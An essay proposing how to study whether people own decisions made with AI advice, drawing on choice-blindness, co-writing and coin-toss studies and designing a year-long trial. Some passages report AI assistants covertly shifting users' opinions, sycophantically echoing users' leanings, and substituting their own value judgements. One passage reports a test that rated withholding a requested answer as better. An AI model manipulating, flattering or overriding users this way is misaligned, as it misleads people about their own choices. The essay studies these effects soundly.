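If a user can misjudge how much an adviser influenced her, she may also feel in charge when she was not. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, a 2005 paper in *Science* by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues, shows how mistaken people can be about this. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

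Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made, and some of their reasons could not have been the original ones. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this "choice blindness".

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). People filled in a paper survey that secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When they reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

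An assistant can easily alter what Hanna said about her jobs, though it cannot swap the jobs themselves without her noticing. Suppose she writes that payroll has been dull since her favourite colleague left, and the assistant replies, "So you've outgrown the role." If she accepts this and explains why she has outgrown it, she is in much the same position as the people who defended reversed answers. She might later sincerely tell her sister that outgrowing the role had been her reason all along.

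### Shifts in opinion that people don't notice

This kind of influence can occur without trickery. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

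People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. Those with the assistant still wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they weren't just accepting text to finish quickly. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction (d = 0.19).

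Few people saw that the suggestions were one-sided. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Yet the share of participants who disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" was only 10% among those who shared the assistant's opinion and 30% among those who didn't.

The evidence that people overlooked their own change of mind is weaker. About a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who didn't, said it had inspired or changed their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that the majority were unaware of its effect. But the favourable assistant raised the share of positive answers by only 10 percentage points, so many people who denied it had influenced them may have been right. The researchers also did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion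 might have committed people to it. So they could show that the groups differed on average, but not which individuals had changed their minds.

Two later experiments had similar results with more contentious subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that the opinions of the 2,582 participants moved towards those of the AI that suggested text to them. The subjects included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants again tended not to notice the bias or any change in their own thinking. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after the task, but "nothing helped".

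That result poses a problem for Christman's test, on which a view is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it came about. People whom the researchers warned afterwards learned something about where their opinions had come from, and the opinions still shifted. Perhaps they reflected and agreed with the new view, in which case they pass the test. But a general warning that the AI was biased does not tell anyone which of her own beliefs it affected, and someone who assumes that the warning applies only to other people has not reflected on her own history.

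### What ownership scales can miss

Jakesch and colleagues did not use an ownership scale, but participants who had typed most of a post themselves would probably have agreed that it "felt like my own work" and "reflected my own reasoning", two items from the negotiation study. The people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected would presumably have agreed that the choice was theirs. A high ownership score can therefore come from someone who worked out the decision herself or from someone who did not notice the help. Low scores are easier to interpret, because people usually give them when they know that someone else did the work, as in the goal-writing experiment.

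Researchers could check the feeling of ownership against the transcript. They could ask Hanna to write down her reasons before the conversation, then list them again afterwards and say where each one came from. Suppose she claims four of the five reasons on her second list as her own, but two of those four were missing from her first list and the assistant was the first to mention them in the chat. Those two probably came from the assistant. She may have forgotten to write them down the first time, so researchers shouldn't make much of a single reason. But if people regularly claimed the assistant's reasons as their own, researchers should trust their ownership scores less.

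These experiments don't show that people are as easy to mislead about major life choices. Judging a stranger's face takes seconds and doesn't commit anyone to anything. Most people have no reason to hold a firm opinion on whether social media is good for society, and Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only minutes after the writing task. Hanna has been bored for a long time and will have to live with the result of her decision. She also knows her sister well, and would notice if an assistant told her that she had never liked her sister.

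People often take a long time over a decision because the options are evenly balanced, and then a small push may be enough to change the choice. Suppose 100 people's inclinations to leave their jobs follow a bell curve centred on indifference, so that 50 would leave and 50 would stay. If an assistant moved everyone towards leaving by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect Jakesch and colleagues found, 58 would leave. Nobody has shown that an assistant can shift inclinations like these by that much, but if one did, the eight extra people who left would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

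### In defence of satisfied users

There is still a strong case against ignoring what users say about their decisions. Many people who let an assistant decide do so deliberately. Deliberating takes time and can be miserable, and a person may reasonably prefer a good enough answer tonight to the best answer after a month of worry. Someone who defers on purpose still chooses how the decision is made. People defer in this way to doctors, accountants and older siblings, and nobody usually thinks they have lost anything.

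Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is neither inherently disempowering nor inherently a problem, and that adults sometimes voluntarily hand authority to others. They also say that the high ratings users gave flagged conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their rating scheme can't distinguish someone who knowingly asks Claude to choose between two jobs from someone who has stopped trusting her own judgement, because the two look the same in a transcript. Anthropic's summary describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and people are generally entitled to hand over their own decisions.

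Satisfaction is also evidence about a person's interests. Paul knows how much he hates making decisions, what he would have done without the assistant and whether the new job suits him. A researcher who has read one conversation knows none of this. Some people in Anthropic's guidance study said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Without an AI to defer to, they might have had to face an immigration form or a debt on their own. If they say they were glad of the help, it would take a lot of evidence to show that they were wrong.

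Overruling them would also be paternalistic. A researcher who tells Paul that his contentment doesn't count, because he should have weighed the options himself, is replacing his ideal of a well-run life with her own. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which substitutes its value judgements for the user's "risks disempowering them", even if the substitution is well intended, and researchers who do the same run the same risk. Users are affected when developers act on such findings. In one test, Sharma and colleagues treated refusing to make a value judgement for a user, or referring her back to her own values, as better than giving her the direct answer she had asked for. A user who has thought about her values for weeks could find this infuriating, and it would override her choice to hand over the judgement.

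A measure could also reward assistants just for using the right phrases. Sharma and colleagues found that the AI model they used to judge replies sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". If the assistant had said this before picking Paul's job, the decision would not have been any more his own.

These arguments make a convincing case for respecting deference, but they don't show that satisfaction measures who decided. Paul can be right that he is better off and also agree that the assistant made the choice. Recording that fact is not a criticism of him, and it would be paternalistic only if someone used it to stop him from deferring again.

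The defence also depends on people knowing what they are deferring to. Someone who hands a decision to a doctor has a rough idea of how doctors reach their conclusions. Many of the people who called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" evidently did not realise that it would have backed the other side if they had argued for it. If Hanna agrees to follow an independent opinion and gets one that reflects her own mood, she has not received what she agreed to. Someone who does not realise that an assistant has changed her mind has not agreed to defer to it.

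### Telling chosen deference from unnoticed influence

A researcher therefore needs to know whether the person meant to hand over the decision, whether she can tell afterwards what the assistant contributed, and whether she would still accept that contribution if she knew how the assistant arrived at its advice.

Researchers can easily ask users before the conversation whether they want the assistant to supply facts, help them think, recommend an option or decide for them. If Paul ticks "decide for me" and the assistant does, he has deferred deliberately. If Hanna ticks "help me think", gets a recommendation in the second reply and resigns because of it, she has given away more of the decision than she meant to. She might have legitimately changed her mind during the conversation, so researchers should also ask about that afterwards. The first question could make people more careful, and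 researchers can measure this effect by having a randomly chosen group skip it.

Comparing people's reasons with the transcript would show how much they know about the assistant's contribution. People who deferred on purpose should be able to say that the reasons were mostly the assistant's, or that they never asked for any. People who were influenced without noticing would tend to claim the assistant's reasons as their own.

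To find out whether someone would accept the assistant's part in her decision, researchers would have to tell her something more specific than "the AI may be biased". They could send the same assistant Hanna's original request and a version with the same facts, reworded so that she seems to favour staying. They would need to send each version several times, because an assistant can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it recommends leaving in nine out of ten replies to her own wording and in two out of ten replies to the altered one. Researchers could show Hanna this result and ask whether she stands by her decision.

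She might say she had wanted to leave anyway and only needed encouragement, which is a reason to believe the decision was hers. Or she might be shocked, because she had thought the assistant was weighing the jobs when it was mostly responding to her tone. Paul might be shocked too, because he thought he was deferring to a better adviser than the one he got. Researchers would have to think carefully before showing such a result to anyone who had already resigned, since it could cause real distress. Showing it while the person can still change her mind would be kinder and more useful.

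These questions rely on self-reports, so researchers would also need an experiment that doesn't. They could randomly vary something small and honest, such as whether the assistant first presents the case for leaving or the case for staying. If more people left when the case for leaving came first, and hardly anyone thought the order had mattered, at least some of them must have been influenced without noticing. The experiment would not show which ones. Researchers couldn't find out by looking only at people who denied any influence, because the order might also affect who denies it.

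Many people will fall somewhere in between. Hanna may have knowingly asked for a recommendation without realising that the assistant also chose the standards for judging the two jobs. She would then have deferred to it deliberately on which job to take, but unknowingly on how much living near her sister mattered.

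## How can a study test whether a choice holds up over time?

Hanna's view of who decided may change in the year after she resigns. She could forget what the assistant contributed, or realise in November that it had determined how much weight she gave her sister. To test whether the kind of help people get affects how well their choices hold up, researchers would have to assign the help at random and keep questioning participants for about a year. Other studies have already tried most of these steps.

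### Four kinds of help

Suppose researchers recruit employed adults who are seriously thinking of leaving their jobs and expect to decide within two months. Before getting any help, everyone lists the options they see, rates their leaning from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to leave), and writes down their reasons. They also say whether they want facts, help with thinking, a recommendation, or a decision made for them. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of four groups.

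| Group | Help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | An assistant discusses the decision for 20 minutes and recommends an option |
| Questions | The same assistant only asks questions, such as what would make the person regret staying |
| Written reflection | The person answers similar questions on a form, without AI |
| No aid | The person decides as they otherwise would, and gets access to an assistant when the study ends |

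If the assistants are otherwise alike, the difference between the first two groups shows the effect of a recommendation. Comparing the questioning assistant with the form shows what the AI adds. It may add little, based on the career-goal study by Schimpf and colleagues.

Assistants do not always follow their instructions. In the UK trial of personal advice, the chatbot made suggestions even to people who were there to talk about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues had a second AI model count the actionable suggestions in each conversation, relative to its length. Researchers could run the same count on the questioning assistant to check that it refrained from making suggestions.

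People in the no-aid group may use ChatGPT at home. Researchers should ask about this in every survey but still count these people in their original group. People who seek advice probably differ from those who don't, so removing them would undo the randomisation.

An assistant that wrongly recommends resigning can do real damage. Luettgau and colleagues built a filter for harmful messages in their trial by having clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors grade examples of good and harmful advice, then training a model on the grades. A study about jobs would need to protect participants at least this well.

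### When to ask what

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| A few days before the help, and again just before it | Leaning, options and reasons both times; decisional conflict, general self-efficacy and decision self-efficacy once |
| Right after the help | Leaning, reasons and where each came from; decisional conflict; satisfaction |
| Within days of deciding | Decisional conflict, ownership, perceived authorship, willingness to answer for the decision |
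| One month after the help | Whether the person has decided and acted; ownership; regret, if they have decided |
| Six months after | The same, with the added statements about authorship and responsibility; whether they would choose the same again; reasons |
| Twelve months after | The same as at six months; decision self-efficacy; a new decision made without an assistant |

Researchers need to measure general self-efficacy only once, because it hardly changes. They should take the first measure of ownership before people settle into the choice, and the first measure of regret before people know how the choice turned out.

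All the later surveys should be timed from the day people got help. If they were timed from the decision, people who never decided would never get a survey, and if one assistant made people decide faster, its group would be surveyed sooner after the help than the others. Only the questionnaire about the decision itself should wait until the person has decided. A weekly text message asking "Have you decided yet?" would be enough, with a yes triggering the questionnaire. Hanna, who resigned within days, would get hers the following week.

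Answering so many questions could itself make people think harder about the decision. To measure this, researchers could give a randomly chosen part of each group only the first and last surveys.

### What counts as holding up

A choice holds up fully if the person carried it out, has not reversed it, would choose the same again, and can explain it with reasons of their own. The same test applies to a choice to stay, which the person may carry out just by turning down the offer.

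The last condition allows reasons that were not on the person's first list. Hanna may have learnt something, or the assistant may have mentioned a reason that she then made her own. But she should be able to say why the reason matters in her life and what would have made her decide differently. If she can only repeat that the new job offered "growth", the reason may still be the assistant's.

Researchers should report the four parts separately, because people can carry out a choice and stick with it for reasons that have little to do with ownership. One such reason is inertia, as a study of coin tosses clearly shows. For *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) invited people who were struggling with a decision to a website that tossed a virtual coin for them. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job. Before the toss, people said how likely they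 were to make the change. If the toss favored change, the site encouraged them to make it within two months. Otherwise, it told them to leave things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them two and six months after the toss.

After two months, only half of the people whose coin toss favored a change said they had made one, while 75% of those whose toss favored staying put had stayed put. By six months, roughly 60% in each group had followed the coin. These figures cover all kinds of decisions, including diets and tattoos. People had also made fewer changes by two months than they had predicted, but this gap had disappeared by six months. A study of job decisions that stopped at two months would therefore count many people as having chosen to stay when they just hadn't left yet.

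Reversing a choice can also be a sign of ownership. Suppose Ines, whom the assistant talked into leaving her job, asks her old manager for it back after two months and gets it, explaining that she should have trusted her own judgement. Her decision to return is much more her own than her decision to leave. But a study that measured only persistence would rank her below Paul, who told the assistant to pick and might stay in his new job for years without giving it another thought.

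Asking people whether they would make the same choice again helps, but less than one might expect. Levitt asked this at two months, and the great majority said yes. Their answers correlated only weakly with whether they thought the decision had been correct (0.28), and hardly at all with their happiness at two months (0.10) or six months (0.03). The question evidently measures something other than how life is going. It would be clearer to ask it twice, once given what people know now and once given what they knew when they decided. Ravi, who researched a firm that then went bankrupt, could answer no to the first version and yes to the second.

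### What the coin could measure

Levitt mainly wanted to know whether people who are torn about a major change are better off making it. He could not order anyone to quit a job, and comparing people who quit with people who stay is misleading because they differ in many other ways. So he randomly encouraged some people to change and others not to, a method called randomised encouragement.

| Result | Two months | Six months |
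|---|---|---|
| Extra people who made an important change if the coin said to | 11.1 percentage points | 11.2 percentage points |
| Extra people who quit their job if the coin said to | 5.9 percentage points | 7.0 percentage points |
| Estimated effect of an important change on happiness | +0.55 (not significant) | +2.15 |
| Estimated effect of quitting a job on happiness | +0.91 (not significant) | +5.20 |

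*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), the working paper behind the article, gives the happiness scale as 1 to 10. The article calls it a seven-point scale in places, which can't be right because the average answer at six months was 7.06.

The published numbers imply that, six months on, people whose coin flip came up "quit" were about 0.36 points happier on average than people whose flip came up "stay". If the coin could affect happiness only by making people quit, the extra 7% who quit must account for the whole difference. Their happiness must have risen by an average of 0.36 ÷ 0.07, or about 5.2 points, the last figure in the table.

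$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\text{difference in average happiness}}{\text{difference in share who changed}}$$

A rise of 5.2 points is very large on this scale. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7, so the result is better evidence that quitting helped than of how much it helped. It also applies only to people so undecided that a coin toss could decide for them, not to someone who loves her job. Many of the participants were fans of Levitt's podcast and books.

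The study's conclusions depend on the assumption that the coin toss affected people only by changing what they chose. This is fairly plausible for happiness, because a coin toss comes with no reasons or sympathy, but less plausible for feelings about the decision itself. Levitt suggests that people may have followed the coin partly because giving up control lessens regret. If so, someone who was going to quit anyway might regret it less if the coin also came up for quitting, and the toss would have affected her regret without affecting her choice.

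With AI advice and ownership, the assumption fails. Suppose that 40% of the no-aid group leave their jobs and 50% of the recommendation group do, and that ownership averages 5.8 out of 7 in the first group and 5.2 in the second. Dividing as before gives −0.6 ÷ 0.10 = −6. This would mean that following the advice moves a person from the top of the ownership scale to the bottom, which is not credible. The calculation attributes the whole difference in ownership to the extra 10% of the group who left. But everyone in the recommendation group heard the assistant's view, and hearing it could also have lowered ownership among people who would have left anyway and among people who stayed.

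Randomising who receives a recommendation lets researchers estimate the effect of receiving one, which in this example is a loss of 0.6 points, but not the effect of following one. Looking only at those who followed the advice would not solve this, because many of them were already leaning that way and would report high ownership whatever the assistant said.

### When people come to like what they chose

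Suppose that before the conversation Hanna leans only slightly (55) towards leaving, and six months later she is sure that the new job was always the better one. She may be reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's actions. Giving up a permanent job conflicts with the thought that it had real advantages, so she comes to see those advantages as smaller.

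In a long line of experiments that began with Brehm's in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. For fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing had changed what people wanted.

Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. In their example, Jane and John both rank one item seventh and another ninth. Jane then chooses the seventh-ranked item, and John chooses the ninth. Since no ranking is perfectly accurate, John's choice suggests that he may have liked the ninth item more than his ranking showed. If he ranks it higher the second time, he may only be correcting an error.

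The same thing could happen with jobs. Suppose 100 people rate their old and new jobs equally on a hurried first questionnaire, although half actually prefer the old job by 10 points and half prefer the new one by 10 points. Each person picks the job they prefer. On a second, more careful questionnaire, everyone rates the job they picked 10 points higher. Choosing would seem to have changed their minds, even though their preferences were the same all along.

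Earlier studies often included a comparison group that ranked the items twice without choosing, but this did not always help. About a quarter of people choose the item they had ranked lower, and researchers commonly excluded them from the choosing group, while the comparison group still contained people like John. Chen and Risen also found the pattern in people who ranked the items twice before choosing, so the choice could not have caused it.

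The critique does not rule out dissonance reduction. Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined studies designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. A follow-up study should allow for both possibilities, since Hanna could have wanted the new job more than she first admitted and also raised her opinion of it after choosing it.

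Researchers should ask people which way they are leaning twice before giving any help. If Hanna answers 45 on Monday and 65 on Thursday, a later answer of 70 is not much of a change. Researchers should also compare the groups as the computer formed them, rather than comparing people who left with people who stayed, because errors in the first ratings should be about equally common in every group the computer formed.

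Dissonance may differ between the groups, because people who feel that a choice was theirs may have more to justify than people who can say the assistant told them to do it. Low regret in the questioning group could therefore partly reflect more rationalising. Hanna's first list of reasons can help detect this. If she wrote in March that the council job she turned down was secure and close to her sister, and in September cannot think of anything good about it, she has probably been rationalising.

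### Adapting, and judging by new standards

People also adapt to what they cannot undo. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported in 2002 that people who had to keep the photograph they had chosen liked it more than people who could still exchange it. Once the council has filled Hanna's post, she may grow fonder of the software firm for the same reason. Her satisfaction would be real, but it would not show that she had chosen well or made the choice herself.

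Researchers should record at each survey whether the person can still reverse the decision and, if not, when that chance ended. Once it has ended, they can ask, "If your old employer offered you your job back on the same terms tomorrow, would you take it?" Someone who has only made the best of her choice may hesitate, even though her regret score is low.

Another problem is that the meaning of a person's answers can change over time, which health researchers call response shift. After living with an illness for a year, patients may rate their health as "good" by a standard they would once have rejected. In the job study, Hanna might rate her confidence in making decisions at 70 in March and 60 a year later. She may have become less confident, or she may have learnt how much she used to overlook and now judge herself more strictly.

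One remedy is to ask Hanna at twelve months to rate how confident she was in March, using her current standard. If she says 40, she believes she has improved, although her two original ratings suggest the opposite. But memory is unreliable, and people like to think they have made progress. Researchers could also show everyone the same two short stories at each survey, such as one about a man who follows his brother's advice without question and one about a woman who argues with her brother for a week, and ask how much each character's decision was their own. Because the stories don't change, if Hanna's ratings of them fall by a point over the year, she has probably become stricter about what counts as one's own decision.

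### People who stop answering or never decide

The people who answer a survey after a year may not be typical of those who began. About 30% of Levitt's participants had named a friend or relative he could also survey, which gave him some information about people who had stopped replying. At six months, among participants whose friends or relatives described them as happier than average, 82% of those who had made a change answered their own survey, compared with 69% of those who had not. The gap was smaller among less happy people (69% and 64%). The numbers are too small to be certain, but happy people who have made a change do seem more likely to respond. Levitt estimates that this bias exaggerated the simple difference in happiness between changers and non-changers by about 20%.

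Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are safer, because similar people should drop out of each group. But if people who took the assistant's recommendation and regret it are ashamed to say so, more unhappy people will drop out of the recommendation group than out of the others. A friend can help confirm facts, such as whether someone has resigned, but is much less useful for judging whether that person still owns the decision. On important decisions, Levitt's participants and their friends agreed about 90% of the time on what the participant had done.

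Researchers can also calculate how much missing answers could change the result. If 70 of 100 people reply and 56 of them would choose the same again, the share is 80%. If all 30 nonrespondents would have said no, the true share is 56%, and if they would all have said yes, it is 86%. A difference between groups that remains even under the least favorable assumptions about missing answers is very solid, though few differences will meet this test.

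Regret also can't be measured in people who have not yet decided. Suppose that after six months 90 of 100 people in the recommendation group have decided, compared with 60 of 100 in the questioning group. The extra 30 may be people who find decisions hard, and they could raise or lower the recommendation group's average regret regardless of the advice.

To allow for this, researchers can calculate the recommendation group's average regret twice, once without the 30 people with the highest regret and once without the 30 with the lowest. Apart from sampling error, the average for people who would have decided whichever assistant they used lies between these two results, as long as the recommendation didn't put off anyone who would have decided after questions. If both results are above the questioning group's average, the recommendation probably increased regret.

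Researchers should also ask people who are still in their old jobs whether they decided to stay or never made up their minds, since the two look the same from outside. Those who haven't decided can answer the Decisional Conflict Scale again instead of the regret scale. Researchers should report how many people are in each group, without assuming that delay is a failure. Someone who is waiting to hear about a promotion in May, for example, might have good reason to take longer to decide.

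### How many people the study needs

Chi and colleagues planned their goal-writing experiment to detect a difference of d = 0.30 with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is that large. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.09} \approx 174.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A more exact calculation gives 176.

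Each group needs 176 people at the end of the study. If 70.6% return, as in the two-week goal-writing experiment, each group must start with about 250 people (176 ÷ 0.706), or about 1,000 across four groups. If only half return after a year, each group must start with 352. If, in addition, only 60% of those who return have made their decision, a comparison of regret must start with about 587 people per group, or nearly 2,350 in all.

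Halving the effect size d quadruples the number of people a study needs. Detecting the difference of d = 0.08 that Schimpf and colleagues found between an AI coach and written reflection would take about 2,450 people per group, before allowing for dropout. Researchers with a normal budget should choose one main comparison in advance, probably the recommending assistant against the questioning one, and treat the rest as exploratory.

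Encouragement studies need even more people. When a coin toss changes the choices of only 7% of people, the difference between the groups is 7% as large as the effect on those who changed. Detecting that difference takes about 200 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.07²) as it would if everyone followed the coin. This is why Levitt's estimate for quitting a job was so imprecise, even though more than 1,300 people answered the two-month survey about that decision.

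### Reading the scores together

After a year, the researchers will have several scores for each person, and the same combination of scores can have more than one explanation. In the invented profiles below, conflict was measured just after the decision and the other scores six months after the help, unless the profile gives another time. Conflict and regret are scored from 0 to 100, and ownership from 1 to 7. Researchers must ask some of the questions early in the study because people may have forgotten the answers by the end.

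| Profile | One reading | Another reading | Question that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict 10, regret 5, ownership 2 | She handed the decision over on purpose and is content | She drifted into following the advice, and it happened to turn out well | Before the conversation: "What do you want the assistant to do for you?" |
| Conflict 10, regret 5, ownership 6.5 | She worked the decision out herself | She took over the assistant's reasons without noticing | "Where did each of your reasons come from?", checked against her first list and the transcript |
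| Conflict 45, regret 5, ownership 6 | She found the choice hard and settled it | She has talked herself into it since | "What was the best reason for the option you turned down?", checked against her first list |
| Conflict 15, regret 65, ownership 6 | She decided carefully and was unlucky | She accepts that she decided badly | "Knowing only what you knew then, would you choose the same again?" |
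| Conflict 15, regret 65, ownership 2 | The assistant talked her out of what she wanted | She decided for herself and disowned the choice when it went wrong | Within days of deciding: "Did you go against your own judgement?" |
| Conflict 10, regret 10, ownership 3 at one month and 6 at twelve | She has made the choice her own by living with it | She has forgotten how much the assistant did | "What did the assistant contribute?", checked against the transcript |
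| Back in her old job, regret 70 about leaving, ownership 2 for leaving and 6.5 for returning | She took back a decision that had never been hers | The new job was bad, and she would have kept it otherwise | "Would you have gone back if the new job had turned out well?" |
| Still undecided at six months, conflict 50, no regret score | She is still weighing the options | She has stopped thinking about it | "What have you done in the past month to help you decide?" |
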